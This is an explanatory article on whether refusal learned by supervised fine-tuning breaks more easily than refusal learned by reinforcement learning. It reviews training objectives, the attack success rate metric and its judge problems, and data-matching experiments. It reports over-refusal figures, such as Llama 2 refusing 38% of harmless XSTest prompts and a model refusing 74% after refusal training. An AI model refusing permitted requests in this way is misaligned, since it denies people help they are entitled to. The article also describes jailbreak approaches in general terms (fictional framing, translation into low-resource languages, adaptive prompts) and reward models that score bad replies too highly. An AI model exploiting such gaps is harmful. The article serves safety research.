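# Whether refusal learned by supervised fine-tuning breaks more easily than refusal learned by reinforcement learning

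## How models learn to refuse and how refusal is tested

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that turn such models into chat assistants want them to decline some requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbor's email account, and train them to do so in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect written refusals and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Models trained either way usually refuse plainly worded harmful requests. Researchers disagree about which kind of refusal holds up better when somebody disguises, rewords, or translates the request, or asks for a kind of harm that never came up in training. Some think RL generalizes better, and some think the result depends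 on the training data. Others think both methods leave the same weakness, called "shallow alignment", because both mainly change the first few tokens of a reply.

The dispute is hard to settle because few comparisons change only the training method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. It then ran RL on the finished SFT model, using another 31,000 prompts and a reward built from human rankings on 33,000 more. In a pipeline like this, the RL model is the SFT model after further training with more prompts and more human judgment.

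The amount of data alone can produce an apparent difference between methods. In mathematical and general reasoning, RL has had a reputation for generalizing, and SFT for memorizing. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gave SFT as many correct replies per prompt as RL had generated, and most of the gap in general reasoning disappeared. When a tenth of the data was replaced with replies from a different model, SFT outperformed RL. These results don't show that the same holds for refusal, but they show how large the confound can be.

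The starting model matters too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning pipeline to two copies of one model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were web text for one and safety text for the other. Their refusal rates still diverged. The effect of SFT also depends on the dataset. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), a study of models that reason at length before answering, only one of the safety datasets improved safety consistently across kinds of harm, while the others improved it marginally or even made it worse.

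### Learning from written refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then picks one, appends it and repeats. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes how pretraining sets those probabilities by training the model to predict tokens in massive amounts of text. This objective gives a higher probability to whichever continuation better fits the training text, regardless of whether it is a refusal or instructions for getting into an email account.

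SFT keeps the same prediction task and changes the text. For one prompt and one reference reply, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $n$ is the number of tokens in the reference reply, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of that reply, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability assigned by the model with weights $\theta$. A reference token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens that the model considers unlikely affect training most.

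To teach a model to refuse the email request, SFT needs only a refusal that someone has already written. Training raises the probability of each token in that refusal, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The example contains no harmful reply. The model is also trained only to continue correct beginnings, but in use it must continue from whatever it has just written, a mismatch called exposure bias.

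Developers mix refusal examples into ordinary instruction data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the data but were enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers can adjust the balance between refusal and ordinary examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) weights the loss on harmful prompts by $\alpha$ and the loss on benign prompts by $1-\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ emphasizes safety more but may make the model less useful. Two SFT models trained with different values of $\alpha$ could easily differ more from each other than either does from an RL model.

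### Learning from rewards and from pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a second model whose only job is to score replies. Labelers compare replies to the same prompt (Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine at a time), and the reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. The language model then trains toward this objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

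$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the expected reward. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the current model writes the reply $y$, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model, whose weights are $\phi$. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference model that is normally the SFT model from which RL started. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of movement. Without this penalty, the model could drift into odd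 replies that the reward model scores too highly, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Suppose the model writes four replies to the email request, and the reward model scores a polite refusal with an offer of legitimate help at +2, a curt refusal at +1, a vague evasion at 0 and a working set of instructions at −3. The average is 0. A typical RL update raises the probability of the two refusals, leaves that of the evasion about the same, and sharply lowers that of the instructions. The model can learn from its own bad attempts this way, but only if it makes them at least occasionally. If all four replies are refusals of similar quality, the scores barely differ and the model learns almost nothing from the request.

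Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and solve it on paper. The best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

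In a comparison of two replies to the same prompt the last term cancels. Write $s_\theta(y)$ for what remains, the first term on the right, computed with the current model's probabilities $\pi_\theta$. The loss for one pair of replies then needs no reward model:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better reply, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages this loss over a set of pairs fixed before training begins. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. For the email request, DPO needs a pair made up of a refusal and a compliant reply.

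DPO needs a compliant reply to pair with each refusal, and these replies can be hard to get. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, used 91,642 rows of harmful prompts with refusals for SFT, then tried to build DPO pairs from the fine-tuned model's own output. This produced only 1,758 pairs, because the fine-tuned model never complied with most of the harmful prompts. The DPO stage therefore trained on about a fiftieth as many harmful examples as the SFT stage, and only on prompts where SFT had not fully worked.

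### What the label "RL" bundles together

Moving from SFT to RLHF changes at least three things at once, and any one of them could affect how refusal holds up.

One difference between SFT and RL is who writes the training replies. In ordinary SFT, a person or another model writes them, while in RL the model under training does. Training is "on-policy" when the replies come from the current model, and "off-policy" when they come from anyone else or from an earlier version of the model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a reply stops being on-policy once further training has changed the model's weights.

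SFT and RL also differ in how they make bad replies less likely. SFT directly raises the probability of the replies it trains on, and other replies become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. RL and DPO also directly lower the probability of particular replies, which *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls a "negative gradient". In the paper's experiments, methods that used a negative gradient or on-policy sampling generally beat methods that used neither, especially when the best replies were unlikely under the starting model. Plain supervised training could do well when good replies were already likely. The experiments used toy problems and general preference data, not jailbreaks. If the pattern carries over to refusal, I'd expect SFT and RL to differ little on a plain harmful request that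 the model already refuses, and more on a disguised one.

The remaining property is how fine-grained the feedback is. SFT supplies a target for every token, whereas the reward model in RLHF gives one number for a whole reply, with no indication of which sentence earned it. (The KL penalty does act on every token, at least in InstructGPT, but it only measures distance from the reference model.)

Some methods combine these properties differently, so they can help show which one matters. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses SFT on the model's own replies. It samples replies from the target model, finds the prompts that most often produce harmful answers, and uses the safe answers to those prompts as SFT targets. In on-policy distillation, the model writes a reply and a stronger "teacher" model grades every token of it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares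 this to a chess coach rating each of a novice's moves. In the same comparison, RL is like playing without a coach and learning only who won, and imitating a teacher's replies is like watching a grandmaster play in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

| Method | Who writes the training replies | Pushes bad replies down? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | No | Every token |
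| SFT on the model's own replies | The model, with unsafe replies filtered out | No | Every token of the replies that pass the filter |
| DPO | Fixed in advance; often an earlier version of the model | Yes | One comparison per pair |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | Yes, token by token | Every token |
| RL (as in RLHF) | The current model | Yes | One reward per reply |

The table makes on-policy distillation look slightly better than it is. The teacher grades each token given the tokens before it, and in an example from Thinking Machines, it did not penalize a wrong final answer because the answer followed predictably from earlier mistakes. Similarly, if a reply has already begun to explain how to get into the account, the teacher may assign high probability to the next sentence of the explanation and barely penalize it.

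### Four tests and one number

Researchers test whether a refusal holds up by changing the request in four ways.

- Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, are prompts built to get help that the model would refuse if asked directly. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, divide them into white-box attacks, which use the model's internals, and black-box attacks, which only need access to its replies. Black-box attacks include ready-made fictional scenarios and prompts that another language model writes and improves.
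- Rewordings keep the request and change its phrasing, without any search for a phrasing that works.
- Other languages put the same request into, say, Zulu. Refusal training has often been lopsided here; over 96% of the InstructGPT data were English.
- New kinds of harm are categories absent from the refusal training. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard test collection, sort 510 harmful behaviors into seven categories, among them cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. A researcher could train on refusals from some categories and test on the rest.

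The borders are not sharp. Yi and colleagues, for example, file translation under jailbreaks.

The usual yardstick for all four is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply; lower is safer. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, for a behavior $y$, an attack $g$ and a target model $f$,

$$\text{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i), y\right)$$

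where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the prompts that the attack produces, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply cut off at $T$ tokens, and $c$ is a judge that outputs 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Every part of this formula can move the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of $T$ alone could shift ASR by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges of earlier work.

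The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into low-resource languages (languages with little text in the training data) and tried them on three open models. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attempts as successes, while a language model that scored replies on how specific and convincing they were counted 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but didn't help with the request.

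An automated judge may be more lenient to one model than to another. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had eight automated judges score the same replies from two Llama models. With one judge, the older model's attack success rate was 4.4% and the newer model's was 1.9%; with another, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%. Human labels showed little difference between the models. A gap of a few percentage points between an SFT model and an RL model, measured with a single judge, is therefore weak evidence that refusal breaks more easily in one than in the other.

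An attack is also more likely to succeed at least once if it is tried more times. If it works with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it works at least once in $K$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues note that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They also sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, and even their stricter judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests.

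Attacks also differ in whether they adapt to the model under test. A fixed attack uses the same list of prompts on every model, which takes little compute and is easy to repeat. An adaptive attack tunes its prompts against the particular model, which makes it a harder test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against jailbreaks. A fixed list can also make a comparison unfair. If someone tunes the list against an SFT model and then reuses it on an RL model, the RL model will tend to look sturdier because the prompts weren't tuned against it.

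### Why ASR needs a second number

ASR measures only how a model responds to harmful requests, so a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Suppose a test has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, as *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) does. Model A refuses all 450, so its ASR is 0%. Model B gives harmful replies to 10 of the harmful prompts and refuses 15 of the harmless ones, so its ASR is 5%. Model A has the better ASR, but it is useless because it refuses every request. A second measure, over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, which is 100% for A and 6% for B. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the common definition of over-refusal, a refusal where "a safe and plausible answer is possible". One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for.

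Some real models have come close to A. With its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, with no change in training. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts while refusing all but one of the harmful ones, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

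When comparing SFT with RL, a lower attack success rate (ASR) counts in a method's favor only if over-refusal has not also risen. Published results often don't show whether it has. Of the 76 papers on attacking language models that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported ASR and 3 reported any measure of usefulness.

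## The case that reward training generalizes better

The best-known evidence that RL generalizes better than SFT comes from a card game and a street-navigation task, neither of which is related to safety. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model that handles both text and images a first round of SFT. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each, and tested both on a changed version of the task.

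In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave the new values. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" but was tested with relative ones such as "left". Two other tests changed only the images. In one, the model played with red cards after training on black ones, and in the other it had to find its way in cities around the world after training in New York.

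| Change between training and test | Before (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Card color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Direction words, surroundings given as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, surroundings given as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

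The card rows give the share of hands solved, and the direction-word rows give the share of correct steps. RL raised the score in every test and SFT lowered it, once from 80.8% to 1.3%. With new card values, RL gained only about three points, so most of the gap between RL and SFT in that test comes from the drop after SFT. The test in new cities has only 18 routes, of which the model completed 3 before, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL.

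The setup also helped RL, because a checking program told the model when its answer was wrong and let it try again. In the text card game with new values, RL improved the score by 0.48 points with a single attempt and by 5.99 with ten. The main SFT runs used only correct answers, without retries. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but the score on the new rule still fell. They concluded that the memorization comes from SFT itself. Data-matching studies dispute this. One of them, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), suggests that the use of a single fixed prompt template may be the cause.

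Every RL run failed when the team skipped the first round of SFT, because the model rambled and produced nothing the checker could score. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already overfitted badly during SFT. The result therefore applies to RL after a moderate amount of SFT, which is also how OpenAI trained InstructGPT.

Other studies have found similar gaps. *MEM1* (2025) trained agents to answer several questions in one session. The RL model trained on two questions at a time and the SFT model on one to three. With six questions, the RL model had an exact-match score of 1.63 and the SFT model 0.09. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) trained models to predict their own behavior and found that performance after SFT collapsed on question types absent from training. Adding RL afterwards did not restore it.

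A disguised or translated harmful request is like the changed card values in that the underlying task is the same but its surface form differs from the training examples. There are three main arguments for expecting RL to have the same advantage here.

### Penalties for harmful replies

In the card game, the model earned 5 points for a correct equation. It lost 1 point for a legal equation with the wrong total, 2 for an equation with a number that wasn't on the cards, and 3 for any other illegal equation. The model could therefore learn which mistakes to avoid and which were worst.

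For refusal, the equivalent is a low reward for harmful help. If someone wraps the request to break into a neighbor's email in a fictional story and the model starts giving instructions, RL directly lowers the probability of that reply, which SFT can't do. RL can also penalize harmful replies that no developer thought to write down, as long as the model produces them during training. On this argument, RL should work best on requests that the starting model sometimes refuses and sometimes helps with.

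### Many acceptable refusals

A hand of cards may have several solutions, all of which earn the same reward. Refusals vary far more. A model can decline the email request curtly, explain that reading someone's mail is illegal, or suggest asking the neighbor. A reward for harmlessness can be high for all three, whereas SFT on the curt refusal makes the other two less likely, even though they are acceptable. The model may learn to attach one stock sentence to surface features of the training prompts, such as the word "hack", and fail to refuse a harmful request without those features.

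Some theoretical work supports the view that RL generalizes better than SFT. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* analyzes a simplified model in which RL learns a balanced distribution across answers, and argues that this balance supports generalization. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies another simplified setting, finding paths through a network, and proves that SFT essentially memorizes which nodes appear together in the training data. SFT therefore misses connections that follow from the data but never appear there.

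This argument is weaker when SFT uses varied refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) had an instruction-tuned model analyze how and why each request was harmful, then used these analyses as SFT targets. They were much more varied than standard refusals. RL doesn't guarantee variety either, which is one reason for using a KL penalty.

### Staying near the starting model

The remaining argument is that SFT may do more damage than RL to a model's general abilities, most of which come from pretraining. A model relies heavily on these abilities to recognize a harmful request in a story, a paraphrase or a sentence in Zulu, so any such damage should weaken refusal most on unfamiliar requests.

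*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains why RL might do less damage. RL trains on replies that the model already gives, so it mostly reweights existing behavior. Suppose the model answers the email request with a polite refusal 60% of the time, a curt refusal 20% of the time and instructions 20% of the time. If RL removes the instructions and keeps the ratio between the two kinds of refusal, the model refuses politely 75% of the time and curtly 25% of the time. The KL divergence from the original distribution is $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. SFT that teaches the model to give only the curt refusal also makes it refuse every time, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$, about seven times as large.

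Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions and with a reward of either 0 or 1, RL converges to the distribution closest to the original model's that earns full reward. Real neural networks don't meet those conditions exactly, so they also trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings each for RL and supervised fine-tuning, with no explicit KL penalty. Among models with similar scores on the new task, those trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities, as measured by six unrelated benchmarks.

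To find out what drives the forgetting, they built a toy task in which a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could get a perfect score in many ways. They measured how much of its earlier ability to recognize clothes the network had lost. The KL divergence between the original and the trained network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. These figures use the divergence of the old model from the new one. The opposite direction, used in the email example, gave 0.93 in the toy task. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58.

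RL is only one way to keep a network close to the original. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. They also compared four training methods on the science questions. RL that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well as RL that penalized them, while a method similar to DPO, with good and bad replies from outside models, behaved like SFT. This weakens the argument that penalties explain why RL causes less forgetting. Penalties could still matter for refusing disguised requests, which the experiment didn't test.

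*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) is more directly relevant to safety, because two of its test sets for forgetting contain harmful requests. The experiments took instruction-trained Llama and Qwen models and trained them on other tasks. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT raised the score on those questions by 11.1 points and lowered the average on the other tasks by 38.5. RL raised the target score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. The average mixes safety with skills such as mathematics, so it doesn't show how much refusal survived. The experiment also concerns refusal that the models had before this training, so it doesn't show how sturdy refusal is when RL itself teaches it.

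Chen and colleagues agree that training on the model's own replies protects old abilities, and found that SFT on replies resampled at each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting. But in their experiments, KL divergence was not always linked to forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from the divergence on the *earlier* task instead. For refusal, this would mean a small change on the training prompts doesn't guarantee a small change on everything else.

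Closeness can also be a disadvantage. Pretraining teaches a model both how to break into an email account and how to recognize a request to do so, and later training that changes the model little may leave the first easy to elicit. So far, the evidence from refusal training concerns its side effects. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, replaced outside replies to harmless prompts with verified replies from the target model, and over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, though harmfulness rose modestly. *Beyond SFT* reports that safety SFT often reduces reasoning ability even when it improves safety. Both results fit the idea that imitating someone else's replies has harmful side effects, but neither shows that refusals learned on-policy are harder to break.

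### The reward hidden inside imitation

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, offer a mathematical reason for SFT to generalize badly. They rewrite SFT as a kind of RL and look at the reward it would imply. RL changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that most quickly makes reply $y$ more likely. This expression is called the policy gradient. SFT with a single reference reply $y^*$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, with no sampling and no reward. The same direction can be written as an average over the model's own replies:

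$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the reply matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. To check the equation, write the average as a sum over all possible replies, each multiplied by its probability. The indicator removes every term except the one for $y^*$, and there the probability cancels the denominator. Comparing the two expressions shows that SFT acts like RL with the reward

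$$r(x,y) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Supervised fine-tuning can be described as reward training in which only an exact copy of the reference reply gets a reward, however good the other replies are. The implied reward is 1 divided by the probability the model gave the reference reply, so a reference refusal with probability 0.5 gets a reward of 2, and one with probability 0.001 gets 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that such rewards produce oversized, unstable updates and make the model overfit to rare exact matches.

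The model would write the second refusal only once in a thousand attempts, which cancels the reward of 1,000 on average, so SFT doesn't take a step 500 times larger for it than for the first. In the simplest case, where each reply has a single adjustable score, SFT raises the reference's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability. That is 0.5 for the first refusal and 0.999 for the second. RL with a fixed reward of 1 for the reference would raise it in proportion to $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 and about 0.001. For a refusal that the model is very unlikely to write, SFT therefore makes a large update and RL makes almost none.

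For safety, a developer may want the hard push that SFT gives. SFT provides refusals to train on from the start, whereas RL will seldom sample one to reward if the model helps with a disguised request nearly every time, although RL can still penalize the harmful replies.

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that is itself a form of SFT. Their "dynamic fine-tuning" multiplies the loss on each reference token by the model's current probability for that token, treated as a constant, which cancels the inverse weighting. It needs no reward model and no sampling. On five mathematics benchmarks, a small Qwen model averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after the modified version. But on factual questions, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while the modified version lowered it to 30.1%. The modified version learns least from tokens to which the model assigns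 low probability, and in refusal training those could include refusals of the prompts on which the model still gives harmful help. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) instead keeps the SFT loss and makes the training replies more on-policy. If either fix carried over to refusal, the weakness would lie in ordinary SFT and its data, and developers could avoid it without RL.

### What this view predicts for refusal

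Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same harmful prompts, one with SFT and one with RL, until both refuse plainly worded requests equally often. This view predicts that the RL copy will have a lower attack success rate on jailbreaks, rewordings, other languages and new kinds of harm, without refusing more harmless requests. The gap should widen as requests become less similar to the training prompts. SFT might make the model more willing to help with some unfamiliar harmful requests than it was before training, just as SFT made the Llama model worse at navigation. The TARS experiments, which use both methods for safety training, test part of this prediction.

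Whether the card-game results extend to refusal depends on the reward. Chu, Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues all used tasks with checkable answers. For example, a program can check with certainty whether an equation equals 24. Harmlessness has no such check, so the reward has to come from a fallible judge, such as a model trained on human preferences or a safety classifier. *AlphaAlign* (2025), which uses a simplified form of RL for safety, relies on a refusal detector followed by a separate safety model even to measure attack success.

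A model that refuses every request would also earn a high harmlessness reward, just as it would score an attack success rate of zero. In one experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues, refusal training cut unsafe replies from 26.3% to 0.14% on average across three benchmarks, but the model then refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. Adding a reward for helpfulness would discourage this, but someone then has to decide how to weight the two rewards.

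The reward model must also generalize. RL makes high-scoring replies more likely whether or not the scores are correct. If a reward model was trained almost entirely on English comparisons and gives a high score to harmful instructions in Zulu, RL will teach the language model to write them.

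## The case that the training data decide

In most comparisons, RL trains on much more data than SFT. An RL run samples several replies to each prompt and keeps sampling as the model changes, while SFT often gets one reply per prompt, written by another source. On this view, SFT looks brittle because of this difference in data, and it would hold up as well as RL if it learned from as many replies, to equally varied prompts, from a similar source.

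*Beyond SFT* reports that RL made reasoning models safer than SFT did, and suggests that RL generalizes better. But the SFT models learned from ready-made safety datasets, while the RL models learned from their own replies, so the difference in training data could explain the gap just as well.

### Giving SFT as many replies as RL

The most thorough test of the data view uses mathematics. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Yunlong Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning, such as planning, science questions and flight booking. RL raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8 out of 100.

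RL sampled eight replies per problem, while SFT at first got one correct reply per problem, either from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the model that RL had just produced. Both kinds of SFT did about as well as RL on mathematics but scored only 34.9 and 38.7 on the other benchmarks. Hou and colleagues then matched the SFT data to the RL data in three ways.

- Solvable problems: one correct reply for each problem that the model solved at least once during RL, about 10,000 replies in all.
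- Correct replies: as many correct replies to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in all.
- All replies: the same 39,000 plus about 98,000 wrong ones, for a total of about 138,000.

If RL attempted two problems eight times each, and solved problem A five times and problem B never, the SFT data would include one reply to A under the first rule, five under the second and eight under the third. The data would include replies to B only under the third rule, and all eight would be wrong.

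SFT was only slightly behind RL when the correct replies were matched, and the gap closed when all replies were matched, provided that the replies came from the right model.

| Source of the SFT replies | Score with one reply per problem | Score with as many replies as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% larger model | 38.7 | 44.4 |

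The mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but that is about one standard error of the difference, and each score comes from a single training run. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture, half and half, scored 42.6 against 42.5 for RL. These results are good evidence that SFT can match RL here, but only weak evidence that it can beat RL.

Training on more replies also takes more computation, so Hou and colleagues checked whether computation alone explained the gain. They made three training passes through the 39,000 correct replies, which takes nearly as much computation as one pass through all 138,000. The model generalized worse than with the full set. It also did worse when they kept a half, a quarter or an eighth of the replies and repeated them to make up the difference.

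The researchers suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more rare solution methods. A language model sorted the replies into 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. In the replies sampled during RL, 137 of these methods appeared at least 100 times each. The number was 132 in a dataset of eight replies per problem from the RL-trained model, and 101 with one reply per problem. When the researchers left the rarer methods out of the training data, the resulting model used them in correct answers to one benchmark 40 times instead of 108.

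Part of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning, though. The model trained by SFT on single replies from the larger model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, and 0.8% on a closely related test. The MMLU-Pro score is far below what guessing would give. Scores this low suggest that the model often failed to give its answer in a format that could be scored. Without these two tests, the gap between this model and the RL model shrinks from about 9 points to 3.

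The choice of prompts also matters. SFT on the 10,000 solvable problems generalized better than SFT on the larger set that also included problems RL never solved. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, found something similar in models that handle images. They had a model attempt each training example eight times and called the example hard if every attempt failed. A typical RL method learns nothing from such an example, because all eight replies get the same reward, whereas SFT learns from it as much as from any other. In one image-classification experiment, SFT on hard examples raised accuracy by 7.1 points on familiar images and lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic renditions of the same objects. SFT on examples of medium difficulty raised the two scores by 7.3 and 1.4 points. SFT generalized better than RL when the hard examples were removed.

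This remedy would be awkward for refusal, because the hard examples are harmful requests that the model helps with every time, and developers can't simply leave those out.

### The best examples came from RL

These results also partly support the other side, because the data that let SFT match RL came mostly from a model that RL had already trained. With the same number of replies from the larger model alone, SFT reached only 36.7, less than three points above the untrained model. So the experiment shows that SFT can copy what RL has found and generalize as well as RL does, but it doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

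The RL-trained model's replies may have worked so well because the model learned better ways of reasoning through RL, or simply because the replies were close to what the starting model would have written. Hou and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but they didn't test SFT on correct replies from the starting model, which would help to separate the two.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its method samples eight replies per question from the current model, keeps those that are correct and short enough, and trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. A variant used the same filter but sampled less often, so it trained on replies from slightly outdated versions of the model. Based on this comparison, the paper attributes the method's success more to on-policy data than to the training objective.

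SFT of this kind is very close to RL. Take a reward of 1 for a correct reply and 0 for any other, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the current model answers prompt $x$ correctly. The policy gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = p(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, r(x,y)=1\right]$$

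The average on the right is an SFT step on the model's own correct replies. RL only adds the factor $p(x)$, which gives less weight to prompts the model usually gets wrong. Most RL methods also subtract the average reward, so wrong replies get negative weight, but with enough samples this leaves the average step unchanged. If "better data" means fresh, filtered replies from the current model, the two camps' disagreement is partly about what to call the same procedure. The data view differs more from the RL view, and is more useful to developers, if a fixed dataset is enough.

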